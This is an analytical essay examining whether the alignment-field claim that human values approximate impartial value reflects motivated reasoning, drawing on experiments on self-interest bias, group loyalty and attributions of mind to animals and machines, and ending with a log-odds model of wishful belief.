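# Detecting motivated reasoning in the claim that human values approximate impartial value

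## What is claimed about human values, and why bias is suspected

AI alignment research tries to get artificial intelligence to do what people want. Much of it is motivated by the worry that AI systems far more capable than humans might eventually pursue aims of their own, take control of the world's resources, and leave humans powerless or dead. Wanting to prevent this requires no philosophical argument, but many people who work on alignment also think that a future shaped by AI that shares human values would be best even by a standard that gives humans no special weight. The convergence claim is that what is best by human values is also best, or nearly best, by such an impartial standard.

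An imaginary researcher, whose views are fairly common in the field, has two small children and wants them to grow old. She also thinks of herself as impartial, in that a given amount of joy or misery matters the same to her whether it occurs in a human, a pig or a machine. She concludes that if AI with other aims displaced humanity and spread through the galaxy, it would fill the galaxy with things of no worth to anyone, while humans with loyal AI would fill it with good lives, many of them not human. The future she judges best impartially is therefore also the one she wants as a mother.

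She may be right. Still, what is best by one standard is seldom exactly what is best by another, and this agreement is very convenient for her. If the argument had reached the opposite conclusion, she would have had to choose between her principles and her children. It's fair to wonder whether she would have accepted that argument as easily.

Some writers directly allege bias. Matthew Barnett, in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, calls the priority that many people give to preserving the human species "likely rooted in a bias". JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, makes a similar charge against effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. JKM argues that the people in EA who care most about the distant future assume a special status for humans when they prioritise human survival, keeping humans in power, and aligning AI to human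 values. JKM expected some to reply that all three priorities make sense on impartial grounds, and others to reply that a special status for humans is fine. JKM found the first reply plausible and the second disappointing. Only the first is a form of the convergence claim, because people who openly prefer humans don't need to show that human values approximate impartial value.

### Terms

Aligned AI is AI that tries to do what the humans it serves want. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much research uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists don't yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. An AI can meet either definition without being morally good. For example, an AI that helps a poultry company fit more birds into a shed is aligned with the company. Unaligned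 AI is AI whose aims differ from those of the humans who built it. It could be cruel, indifferent, or kinder than its makers.

Impartial value is how good an outcome is when no person, group or species counts for more merely because of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, in which a person is impartial toward a group, in some respect, when her actions don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A claim of impartiality therefore has to specify both the group and the respect. For example, a professor can be impartial between job candidates and between her own children while caring much more about her children than about the candidates. For the convergence claim, the group is every being whose life can go well or badly, which matches what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called judging "from the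 point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

That still doesn't settle how to rank outcomes. The commonest answer in this debate is total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. If w₁, w₂, … wₙ stand for how well each life goes, the value of an outcome is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and one outcome is better than another exactly when its W is larger. As Chappell and colleagues explain in *Types of Utilitarianism*, this gives two ways to improve the world: make existing lives better, or create more good ones. The second is why the debate turns so quickly to galaxies. A future with trillions of good lives swamps anything that happens to the eight billion people now alive, and nothing in the formula requires the trillions to be human.

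Other impartial standards rank futures differently. On the average view, a future's value is W divided by n, so extra lives add nothing unless they raise the average. On critical-level views, a new life is a gain only if it goes better than some threshold. Person-affecting views judge an outcome by whether it is better or worse for particular people, and on most of them nobody is wronged by never having existed. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worst off, whoever they are. Egalitarianism treats inequality as bad in itself. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* illustrates egalitarianism with a world where everyone gets fifty happy years. An egalitarian may prefer it to a world where three quarters of people live to 70 and the rest die at 30, even though the second world's average is higher, at sixty. The choice of standard matters a great deal here. If AI kills everyone and then builds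 a thriving civilization of its own, the total view may count that as a good future with an appalling start, while a person-affecting view will put nearly all the weight on the eight billion deaths.

Partiality is giving extra weight to oneself, one's group or one's species, and it isn't always a vice. Most people think a parent who gave her own child no more weight than any other would be a bad parent, and several philosophers hold that some partiality is morally required and can't be reduced to anything impartial. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good matters equally from the universe's point of view, but asks why that point of view should dominate when a person decides what to do.

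Speciesism is a kind of partiality that treats species membership as morally important in itself. Someone is speciesist if she puts a human before another being that can suffer just as much, has as much to lose, and differs in no way she can name except species. Saving a child before a thermostat isn't speciesist if the reason is that the child can suffer.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who defend the convergence claim mean at least three different things by it, and one person may mean different things at different times. Evidence that refutes one version may not affect another.

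The boldest claim, which we can call the best-target claim, is that human values are the best possible target for AI. However, it's unclear that there is a single target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates three difficulties. People disagree about what AI should aim at. Even after they choose, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. And what they want changes over time, partly under the influence of the AI systems they use, so an AI may shape the standard by which people judge it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add that some of the apparent agreement on aligning AI with "human preferences" is merely verbal, since the phrase can mean many things. They also point out that the humans in question include sociopaths and sadists.

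The usual repair is to say that the target is what humans would value after learning the facts and reflecting on them at length. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives some reason for caution about how much this helps. People with different values often agree for now because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who disagree completely about what a good life is for can both want good hospitals, but they may not still agree once everyone is healthy and rich.

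A more modest version is that aligned AI is better in expectation than unaligned AI. This can be true even if human values are a poor target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best achievable future scores 100, that humans with aligned AI would on average reach 30, and that unaligned AI would on average reach 5. Human values are then far from the best target, but aligned AI is still six times better on average than unaligned AI. To refute the comparative claim, a critic who shows that humans are selfish or cruel to animals must also show that unaligned AI would do at least as well. Defenders usually say that unaligned AI would score very low because the wish to see other kinds of beings flourish is itself a human value. Nate Soares, in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, writes that this inclusive dream is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars", and that an AI won't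 hold it unless someone works out how to put it there. If he's right, an impartial person has a reason to want aligned AI that doesn't depend on loyalty to humans. Whether he is right depends on what unaligned AI would be like, which is mostly an empirical question.

The weakest version, the option claim, is that keeping humans in charge preserves the chance to choose well later. This can be true even if present human values are not good, as long as a handover to unaligned AI would be hard to undo and people who stay in control can still decide in favour of some other kind of mind if they learn that it would do better.

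Simple arithmetic shows the weak point of the option claim. Suppose a human-run future is worth 40, and an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 90 or 10, but nobody can yet tell which. Handing over now is worth 50 on average, so it seems humans should step aside. But if they wait, find out, and then choose the better future, they get 90 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 65. If they would keep control even after learning that the AI-run future is worth 90, because they like being in control, then waiting is worth only 40, which is less than handing over now. So the option claim, which looks the least self-serving of the three, depends on humans being able to overcome their partiality and give up control against their own interest.

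Even critics tend to accept some of this. JKM endorses keeping options open by delaying events that would force civilization onto one path, and presents that as part of an impartial programme. The risk is that people switch between the versions. Someone asked whether human values are really so wonderful can fall back on the option claim, which is easy to defend, and then go on planning as if she had established the best-target claim.

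### Bias, error and dishonesty

Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion is shaped by what the reasoner wants to be true, usually without her noticing. It often affects when she stops checking an argument. For example, she may check it three times if she dislikes the conclusion but only once if she likes it. Each step may look sensible to her, and may even be sensible on its own.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the researcher with two children believes what she says. It also differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes, which doesn't require wanting the belief to be true. A man who is convinced that AI will kill him, and who reads each week's news as further proof, shows confirmation bias about something he dreads. The two often occur together, since people tend to believe pleasant things in the first place,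 but they need different remedies. More evidence from the other side may help someone who only has a fixed idea, but it will help less if he has a stake in how he weighs it.

Plain errors tend to fall in both directions. If a shopkeeper often gives the wrong change and the mistakes nearly always favour him, something besides bad arithmetic is at work. He may be stealing, or he may honestly recount only when the till seems short, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which.

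Open partiality is a further case, and people often confuse it with the others because the word "bias" covers both. Nick Laing commented on JKM's essay that he was "very happy" for people concerned with the long-term future to have a special bias towards humans, and that he didn't think it was very hidden. One can disagree with his ethics, but he isn't rationalizing a convenient conclusion about impartial value, because he doesn't claim to be impartial. Motivated reasoning is a problem for people who say they have set aside their loyalties and then reach the conclusion those loyalties favor.

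A charge of bias concerns how somebody holds a belief and doesn't show that the belief is false. Philosophers call inferring falsehood from bias the genetic fallacy. A mother who insists that her son is innocent would probably insist on it whatever he had done, but he may still be innocent.

Detecting bias requires a pattern in someone's judgments that leans toward what she wants and that her stated reasons don't explain. A suspicious conclusion and a person who benefits from it are not enough. According to the philosopher Brad Hooker's definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone fails to apply a rule impartially when partiality at least sometimes guides her and this conflicts with the distinctions that the rule makes pivotal.

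Suppose a researcher's rule is to count everyone's well-being equally. If she gives an AI civilization a low score because she doubts that its members feel anything, her reason is consistent with that rule. But if she would have assumed that equally strange minds had feelings, on equally thin evidence, provided they were descended from humans, then her verdict is explained by ancestry rather than doubt about consciousness. Or suppose she uses the total view to show how terrible human extinction would be, but switches to a person-affecting view when someone suggests that AIs could supply the missing trillions of lives. Both views are respectable, but she needs a reason to switch between them. Barnett makes this kind of accusation in *The standard case for delaying AI*, where he argues that a case that looks utilitarian depends on non-utilitarian assumptions.

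There is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that favouritism toward humans explains the field's priorities. If it did, the people most worried about AI should think least of artificial minds. A reply posted under *A reflection on the posts I have written* gives figures from the EA Survey, which asked members of the movement whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Overall, about 47% disagreed and 22% agreed, but among respondents who rated AI risks a top priority, about 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. There could still be a subtler bias, since a person can expect most future value to lie in digital minds and still take it for granted that humans should decide which digital minds there will be.

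The same standard applies to the people making the accusation. Barnett openly says he opposes long delays to AI partly because advanced AI could speed up medicine and save lives, "including potentially my own". That's a good reason to want to avoid delays, but it also gives him a personal stake in the view that unaligned AI wouldn't be so bad for the universe, much as the researcher's children give her a stake in the opposite view.

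## How self-interest and group loyalty change moral judgment

The imaginary researcher with two children doesn't feel that she is choosing the conclusion that suits her. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how someone in her position could be biased and still sincere. In this account, she comes to like people who serve her interests, judges them more leniently as a result, and her judgment seems objective to her. Experimenters have tested these steps on ordinary people, mostly with small stakes, and some steps have much better support than others.

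### Why people can't believe whatever they like

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguishes people who want an accurate answer, whatever it is, from people who want a particular answer. The second group try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias lies in how they build the case. For example, students who want to believe that they will do well may remember more of their successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. The memories can all be genuine, but the students don't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, and might even have let them justify the opposite conclusion.

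On this account, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong evidence often forces them to accept things they would rather not. Wishes should therefore have the most influence where evidence is thin or hard to interpret. Nobody can talk herself into believing that she has won a lottery when she can see that her numbers lost, but her wishes have much more room to influence her judgment of how much a civilization of unfamiliar minds would be worth.

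Some of the clearest evidence comes from bargaining. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of experiments in which pairs of people played the two sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same case materials and predicted what a judge who had also read them had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as large as the defendants'. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the two groups can't have differed much beforehand in what they believed about accidents or judges. This removes one of the usual difficulties in telling a wish from a prior belief.

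In the version that Babcock and colleagues ran for *Creating Convergence*, participants also earned money or marks for an accurate prediction, which gave them a reason to set their hopes aside, but they mostly failed to do so. Predictions differed by about $41,800 within pairs who failed to settle, compared with about $6,600 within pairs who settled, and failing to settle was expensive for both sides. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information, which fits Kunda's account well. They also report a similar bias about fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

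An older experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues recount, shows the same thing in a purely moral question. Participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and said how much the second person should be paid. They thought $35.24 was fair when they themselves had worked the ten hours, but $30.29 when the other person had. Equal hourly pay would give about $35.70 and equal pay for the job would give $25, so participants could justify either a higher or a lower answer with a respectable principle.

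### From a favour to a lenient judgment

In these cases people were judging a sum of money. People also judge wrongdoing, and self-interest bias is the tendency to judge a wrongful act, or the person who did it, more leniently when one benefits from the act.

Bocian and Wojciszke (2014), in *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions*, ran three experiments in which participants watched somebody break a rule or cheat for gain. Participants generally judged this immoral, but they were much more lenient when they gained from it too. This seems to be because they had come to like the wrongdoer. Liking statistically accounted for the whole effect, while changes in general mood accounted for none of it. When the experimenters got participants to dislike the wrongdoer, the bias disappeared even though they still benefited, so the evidence for the role of liking is more than correlational.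 If participants had been consciously calculating what was good for them, disliking the person who helped them shouldn't have made much difference.

One of the experiments took place in a university library. Students who owed a fine for overdue books either had to pay it or had a librarian break the rules and waive it for no good reason. A few minutes later, a stranger approached them outside with what looked like a routine survey about university services, which asked whether the library staff were honest, fair and proper. Students rated the staff higher when the librarian had broken the rules for them, giving an average of 6.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.30 from students who had paid.

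In a second paper that year, *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior*, Bocian and Wojciszke (2014) asked other students at the same library to imagine this happening to them and to fill in the survey as they thought they would. Their predictions reversed the actual pattern, with 5.07 for the librarian who waived the fine and 6.11 for the one who imposed it. They applied the rule correctly and expected to keep applying it when their own money was involved. They also failed to predict how much they would like the librarian who waived the fine, which is probably why their other predictions were wrong.

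This comparison involved only 84 students, 73 of them women, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But it illustrates why introspection is a poor guide here. Someone who asks herself "would I judge this differently if I stood to gain?" is in the same position as the students who imagined the fine, and she may sincerely answer no. Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2020) conclude from a wider review, *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements*, that people generally seem unaware of such biases, and that egocentric evaluations appear to them impartial and morally right.

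### Teaching people about the bias, and making them justify themselves

If people don't notice the bias, two obvious remedies are to tell them about it and to make them explain their judgments. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) tests both remedies in five preregistered studies, with hypotheses and planned analyses filed in advance.

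In Study 1, participants spent a minute typing out tongue twisters online. They falsely believed that two strangers had joined them, another typist and a "decider" who would cut each typist's £1 bonus as a penalty for mistakes. All participants were told that their error rate was 23.4% and the other typist's was 12.1%. For some participants, the decider then took only £0.25 from them and £0.75 from the more accurate typist, which was unjust but left them with more money. For the rest, the decider did the reverse, which was just but cost them more. Half of each group had first read a short text explaining the self-interest bias and telling them to judge people by whether they break a norm such as fairness, which made this a 2×2 design. Participants then rated how just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy the decider was, from 1 to 7.

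| Average rating of the decider | No teaching | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust decision, participant gains | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Just decision, participant loses | 3.88 | 4.32 |

Without teaching, participants rated the unjust decider as the more moral of the two. The average ratings differed by a modest 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). If one picked a participant at random from each group, the one who gained would give the higher rating roughly 58% of the time. With teaching, the gap reversed slightly and was too small to distinguish from chance (d = 0.17).

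Lu and colleagues describe this as eliminating the bias, which may be too generous. An impartial judge should rate a just decider clearly above an unjust one, so giving them about the same mark still looks lenient. On the other hand, the "just" decision wasn't perfectly just. Participants had made about twice as many mistakes as the other typist but lost three times as much, and some of their resentment may have been reasonable. (The sample was 688 people. The abstract has 668, but this is evidently a slip, since the researchers recruited 784 and excluded 96, and the degrees of freedom in their tests also fit 688.)

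Study 5 repeated the teaching with 641 people and a cleaner comparison. Participants read short stories about people who cheated in exams, took bribes or violated software copyright. The act was wrong in every version, and only the participant's interest in it varied. This time the teaching made no detectable difference, although it had worked before. Participants whose interests were involved rated the wrongdoer 3.04 on average, compared with 2.67 among the others (d = 0.29). In Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiments, telling people about the bias also changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

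The results for accountability were worse. In Lu and colleagues' Study 2 (967 people), which used the typing task again, half the participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgments in writing. In Study 3 (644 people), which used the stories, half expected to explain their judgments to an experimenter in an audio-recorded interview. The bias appeared in both studies (d = 0.14 in Study 2 and d = 0.39 in Study 3), and accountability didn't significantly reduce it in either. In Study 4 (628 people), everyone expected an interview, and half were told to justify their judgments by social and ethical standards such as norms of justice. The bias was still there (d = 0.25), and the instruction made no significant difference to it. Because Study 4 had no group without accountability, it shows only that people can be biased even when they expect to defend their judgments.

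This result differs from those of many experiments Kunda collected, in which people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The participants in those experiments generally had no reason to prefer one answer. Someone who already wants a particular answer may respond to the prospect of an interview just by preparing a better defence of it. Timing doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Kunda reports that warning people they will have to justify their views helps only if it comes before they see the information, and Lu and colleagues gave the warning in advance.

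A less interesting explanation is that the pressure was too weak. The participants were anonymous online workers who would lose nothing by giving a poor justification. In Study 3, even people who had heard nothing about an interview rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 4.61 out of 7, compared with 5.50 for those who had, so the two groups weren't very far apart. Lu and colleagues suggest testing public reporting, peer evaluation and real damage to people's reputations. Someone who publishes an argument under her own name, for hostile readers to examine line by line, faces much more pressure than the participants did. These studies make it hard to believe that a willingness to give reasons shows that somebody's judgment is unbiased, but they don't show that criticism is useless.

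Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, tested whether people show more of this bias when they have less time and attention to think. They ran six preregistered studies with 1,680 people, using time pressure and a second task that occupied part of participants' attention. If people start from a selfish first reaction and then correct it by thinking, these limits should make the bias worse. The researchers reliably found the bias, but no consistent sign that it depended on the mental resources available. They suggest that people need mental capacity to correct the bias, but also have to notice it, recognise it as inappropriate, or both. The studies took away only a few seconds of thought, so they don't show how someone would judge after thinking about a question for years. But they count against the idea that people correct this bias automatically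 whenever they have time to think.

A more specific remedy has produced the most impressive result. Babcock and colleagues told about half of their bargainers that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses in writing. Among the 26 pairs who didn't do this exercise, 35% failed to settle, and the two sides' predictions of the award differed by $21,783 on average. Among the 23 pairs who did, 4% failed to settle, and the average difference was $4,676. This was one experiment with 98 business students, and I expect a larger replication would find a smaller effect.

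 But asking people to do something with the opposing evidence apparently worked where merely warning them hadn't.

### Biases that people notice and approve of

*People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people often know that moral considerations bias their beliefs and think this quite proper. In the paper, a belief is biased when considerations unrelated to its accuracy, such as the good or bad effects of holding it, help determine whether someone holds it. The finding is an important exception to the pattern described so far, in which people want to be objective and don't realise that they have failed.

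In their first two studies, 347 people considered propositions such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They rated their evidence for each one and whether believing it would make them a better friend or more useful to society. They believed 90% of the propositions they thought their evidence favoured and 17% of the rest. But when the moral value of believing was in the top fifth, they believed 43% of the propositions they thought their evidence didn't favour, and they generally felt justified in doing so. They didn't make this exception for beliefs that would only make their lives easier or make them more popular.

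The second experiment used two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants from the 1990s. Their methods were nearly identical, but one found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers and the other found no difference. Participants who learned of the racial difference rated the quality of that study at 3.49 out of 7, while those who had read only about its methods and aims gave it 3.84. Ratings of the other study hardly changed when people learned its result. People who marked down the study with the unwelcome result were more likely to report that their views about racial respect had influenced them. Across all the groups, 74% thought the amount of influence had been about right. Prior beliefs don't readily explain the pattern, since people in a pilot survey tended to guess that there was a racial difference.

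A later experiment with 800 people is closer to the debate about AI. Participants read one of two results from a Dutch study of puberty suppressants for adolescents with gender dysphoria, one encouraging and one discouraging. Those who worried more about wrongly concluding that the treatment helps were less likely to accept the encouraging result and more likely to accept the discouraging one, even after accounting for their prior beliefs. Those who worried more about the opposite mistake did the reverse. Over three quarters of participants thought they had given each worry the right weight.

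Someone who thinks that mistakenly trusting unaligned AI could kill everybody may, in the same way, demand a lot of evidence before accepting that an AI civilization could be valuable. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to build. But if she then reports the result as her estimate of how valuable such a civilization would be, she has let the harm of being wrong affect her judgment of what is true. A critic horrified by the thought of denying rights to conscious machines can make the same mistake in the other direction, by asking for too little evidence that they are conscious.

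These findings are more compatible with the library experiment than they may seem. People disown a belief that is merely convenient, and they may not notice that convenience has influenced them. They more readily admit a bias they consider decent. A person with both motives could therefore truthfully report the moral one, approve of it, and miss the personal one. The researcher may sincerely say that she holds AI to a high standard because billions of lives are at risk, but her statement doesn't show how much the thought of her own two children influences her.

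Caring about morality doesn't reliably protect people from self-interest bias either. Bocian and Miazek (2026), in *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,473 people, who judged an unfair decision about money that favoured either them or somebody else. Greedy people showed more bias, and people motivated by the interests of others showed less. But people who scored high on a measure of "moral self", a component of moral identity, also showed more bias, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Such people may have a greater need to see decisions that benefit them as fair. This is an uncomfortable result for a movement whose members think of themselves as unusually ethical, although many of them are probably also motivated by the interests of others, which went with less bias.

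### Loyalty to a nation or a party

Preferring human survival may be more like group loyalty than self-interest. Someone who is old, has no children and expects to gain nothing might still care about it, so the preference isn't selfish in the way that enjoying a waived fine is. In a well-known early example, which Babcock and colleagues also recount, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Each university's students counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

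Group members' moral judgments are less uniform than this suggests. *Moral Tribalism* (Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke, 2020) reports four studies, with particular attention to collective narcissism, a defensive belief that one's group is great and that other people don't appreciate it properly. People who score high on it agree with statements such as "Americans deserve special treatment". It overlaps with ordinary attachment to a group, but someone can be glad to be Polish without minding much what foreigners think of Poland.

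In Study 1, 185 Polish and British participants read a made-up news story about a pub owner who threw out some foreign customers after another customer had provoked an argument, and about a prosecutor who dropped the case against the owner. For some participants the owner and prosecutor were compatriots and the customers were foreign, and for the others it was the reverse. Overall, nationality made no significant difference to how moral participants thought the prosecutor was. But people high in collective narcissism rated a prosecutor from their own country nearly half a point higher on a five-point scale, while people low in it favoured the foreign prosecutor by about the same amount. Study 2 found the same pattern in 404 British participants, again with no overall effect of nationality.

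These two studies suggest that people do not automatically side with their own group. Only people with a particular, easily offended kind of group loyalty showed that bias, and those who scored low on this loyalty tended to show the opposite bias. Bocian and colleagues connect the opposite bias to the "black sheep effect", in which people are harder on a misbehaving member of their own group than on an outsider. Something similar may affect critics of the convergence claim. A person who is ashamed of how humans treat animals and proud of not being tribal could judge humanity more harshly than she would judge another species with the same record.

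Study 3 found a far larger effect, but it's harder to interpret. Shortly after the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court despite an accusation of sexual assault, the researchers asked Americans how moral the decision was, and analysed the answers of 382 Republicans and Democrats. The two parties were about three and a half points apart on a seven-point scale. The gap was wider among people high in partisan collective narcissism, but it was also large among low scorers. Group loyalty may affect moral judgment this much when groups are in open conflict. However, researchers can't assign people to parties at random, and much of the gap could come from the parties' disagreements about whether the accusation was true and what kind of judge the country needed.

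Study 4 varied the group's interest directly. In it, 711 Americans read an article about President Trump's decision to remain an ally of Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and rated how moral the decision was. One version stressed that the alliance was good for the American economy, and the other referred to the world economy instead. Mentioning the American interest again had no overall effect, but it raised the moral rating by about a third of a point out of seven among people high in national collective narcissism. The interaction between article version and narcissism explained only an additional 0.4% of the variation in judgments.

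Bocian and colleagues conclude that ordinary identification with a group didn't have the same effect as collective narcissism, which is true when their analysis includes both. When they tested identification on its own, it did strengthen the bias in Studies 2 and 3, and only just in Study 4. Still, the evidence doesn't show that someone is biased towards humans just because she is human. How she is attached to humanity, and whether she sees it as under attack, may matter more than belonging to it.

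### Animals, machines and convenient minds

People can favour humans over other species openly or by adjusting their view of what other beings feel. In *Humans First*, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) found considerable open favouritism. Most participants gave humans priority over animals even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Participants also treated mental capacity as more important when judging animals than when judging humans. This is speciesism, but people who openly put humans first aren't necessarily engaged in motivated reasoning.

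Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, found that people attribute less mind to animals they consider edible. That could be because people choose to eat animals they already think have less of a mind. So the researchers also asked meat-eaters to consider a cow and a sheep, one of which would be moved to another paddock and the other killed for food. Participants attributed less mind to an animal when it was going to be killed for food. In a further experiment, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less mind to the animal it came from than did people who expected to eat fruit. An animal's mental capacities don't depend on whether someone plans to eat it, so these results are hard to explain as a response to evidence.

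Motives can also lead people to see more mind in animals. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants commonly believed that animals suffer in the same way humans do, while thinking they lacked the evidence for it. They apparently thought it was the decent thing to believe. It would be odd to call only meat-eaters biased, even though these participants may well be right about animals.

A similar bias appears when AI is involved. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three preregistered studies with 1,259 people on wrongs involving both a human and a machine. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or somebody called Alex had put a self-driving Tesla into its "Assertive" mode, after which it hit a pedestrian. They also imagined the car in a gentler mode, in which it stopped in time. Participants judged themselves slightly less harshly than Alex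 for the accident. They also credited the car with more agency when they owned it (3.9 out of 7) than when Alex did (3.5).

In the second study, 587 people judged a decision about how to split $10 with a stranger. An AI adviser, Delphi, had described keeping $8 and giving $2 as either ethical or unethical. When Delphi had approved this split, participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged someone else who had made it, and when Delphi had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly. In the third study, participants judged people of their own gender instead of themselves. The reported pattern was similar, although the significance tests printed for the two main comparisons seem to have been swapped.

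In the Tesla study, people saw more of a mind in the car because it was convenient, since a car with a mind of its own can take some of the blame. This counts against the simple theory that people always play down what machines are. It's only indirectly relevant to impartial value, which depends less on whether an AI can act responsibly than on whether its life can go well or badly for it. The convenient answer to that second question is probably no, because a machine that could suffer might have a claim on us, as a cow does. But this is an extrapolation from experiments about meat. A person could also easily believe that an AI has enough agency to be blamed without believing that it feels enough to be owed anything.

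### How far this resembles a stake in humanity's future

The participants in Lu and colleagues' first study stood to gain or lose an extra 50 pence. A person who thinks AI might kill her family has far more at stake, but the experiments don't show that her bias is correspondingly larger. They mostly compare having a stake with not having one, and provide little evidence about how bias changes as the stake grows. A larger stake gives someone a stronger wish for a particular answer, but also a stronger reason to get the answer right. If unaligned AI is coming, a comforting mistake about what it will do could be fatal. However, a mistake about whether its civilization would have impartial value wouldn't harm her personally, so she has less reason to guard against wishful thinking on that question.

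A more serious difference is that the bias in Bocian and Wojciszke's experiments depended on liking a particular person who had done the participant a favour. It vanished when participants disliked that person. The researcher who concludes that the galaxy would be better in human hands has received no such favour. She may feel warmly towards humanity, or towards the people she imagines living in that future, but it is unknown whether this would bias her judgment in the same way. The lawsuit experiments, which found a large bias, are a closer match in this respect because they involved an argument about a body of evidence and had no benefactor.

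It's also unclear whether a distant, imagined stake is enough to bias judgment. The students who only imagined a waived fine predicted no leniency. In another experiment, Bocian and Wojciszke gave 64 students stories about jobs, internships and free flats, and it made no difference whether the students imagined themselves or a named stranger as the person affected. But the participants in Lu and colleagues' later studies were also reading stories, and they did show the bias. Nobody has established why imagined interests have an effect in some studies and not in others. The stake may be more vivid to a researcher who thinks about extinction every working day than to someone who treats the far future as an intellectual puzzle.

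National loyalty differs from loyalty to humanity in that experimenters can question people on both sides. They can ask British participants to compare Britain with Poland, then ask Poles the same question and see whether the answers reverse. They can't ask non-humans about the worth of a human future, so if all humans share a bias, comparing groups of people won't reveal it. They can still compare people who differ in how strongly they are attached to humanity, or in how much they expect to lose.

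The judge in the bargainers' case had already awarded $30,560, so they could also find out if their predictions were far too high or too low. Nobody in this debate can check an estimate of a galaxy's impartial value that way, and by Kunda's account, reason restrains wishful thinking least on questions like that.

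## How to tell a wish from a prior belief

In the lawsuit experiments, chance decided who wanted the plaintiff to win, but the imaginary researcher's wish was not randomly assigned. She wants a particular answer about what a human future is worth, and she also has years of beliefs that bear on the question. Either could explain her answer, and if it came from her beliefs alone, it might not be biased.

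### Honest readers who disagree

Two people with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same report without either reasoning badly. For example, a neighbour tells two people that she has just seen a wolf in the park. One has walked there every day for forty years without seeing anything bigger than a fox, so he assumes it was a dog. The other heard on the radio that a wolf had escaped from the zoo, so she takes her children indoors. They might also disagree because only one of them knows how poor the neighbour's eyesight is.

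An honest reader may judge a study partly by what it found. Suppose a study is equally likely to be sound, and so report the truth, or worthless, with a result no better than a coin toss. A reader is 90% sure of some claim, and the study supports it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, she should now think the study is 64% likely to be sound. If it had reported the opposite, she should have thought it 17% likely. The study's methods are the same in both cases, and she has no wish for the claim to be true or false. People reason the same way when they distrust a thermometer that shows 45 degrees in a snowstorm. But an outsider who saw her praise the study when it agreed with her, and dismiss it when it didn't, would probably call her biased.

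### Adding the wish to the sum

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gives a simple model of how a wish could enter this calculation. It works in log-odds. If someone gives a claim probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and likelier claims have positive log-odds. The convenient thing about log-odds is that each new influence on a belief is just another number to add:

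log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × d

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. With only the first two terms on the right, the equation is Bayes' rule. In the last term, d is how much more the person wants the claim to be true than false, and φ is her susceptibility, meaning how far her wishes sway her. A motivated reasoner in effect treats her wish as one more piece of evidence. If her φ is zero, even an enormous stake in the question doesn't bias her.

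Suppose three people see evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69.

| Reader | Prior belief | Prior log-odds | Evidence | Wish | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even prior, no wish | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Even prior, with a wish | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Favourable prior, no wish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.80 |

The second reader is biased and the third isn't, but both saw the same evidence and end up at 0.80. An observer who knows only the evidence and their final beliefs can't tell which one is biased.

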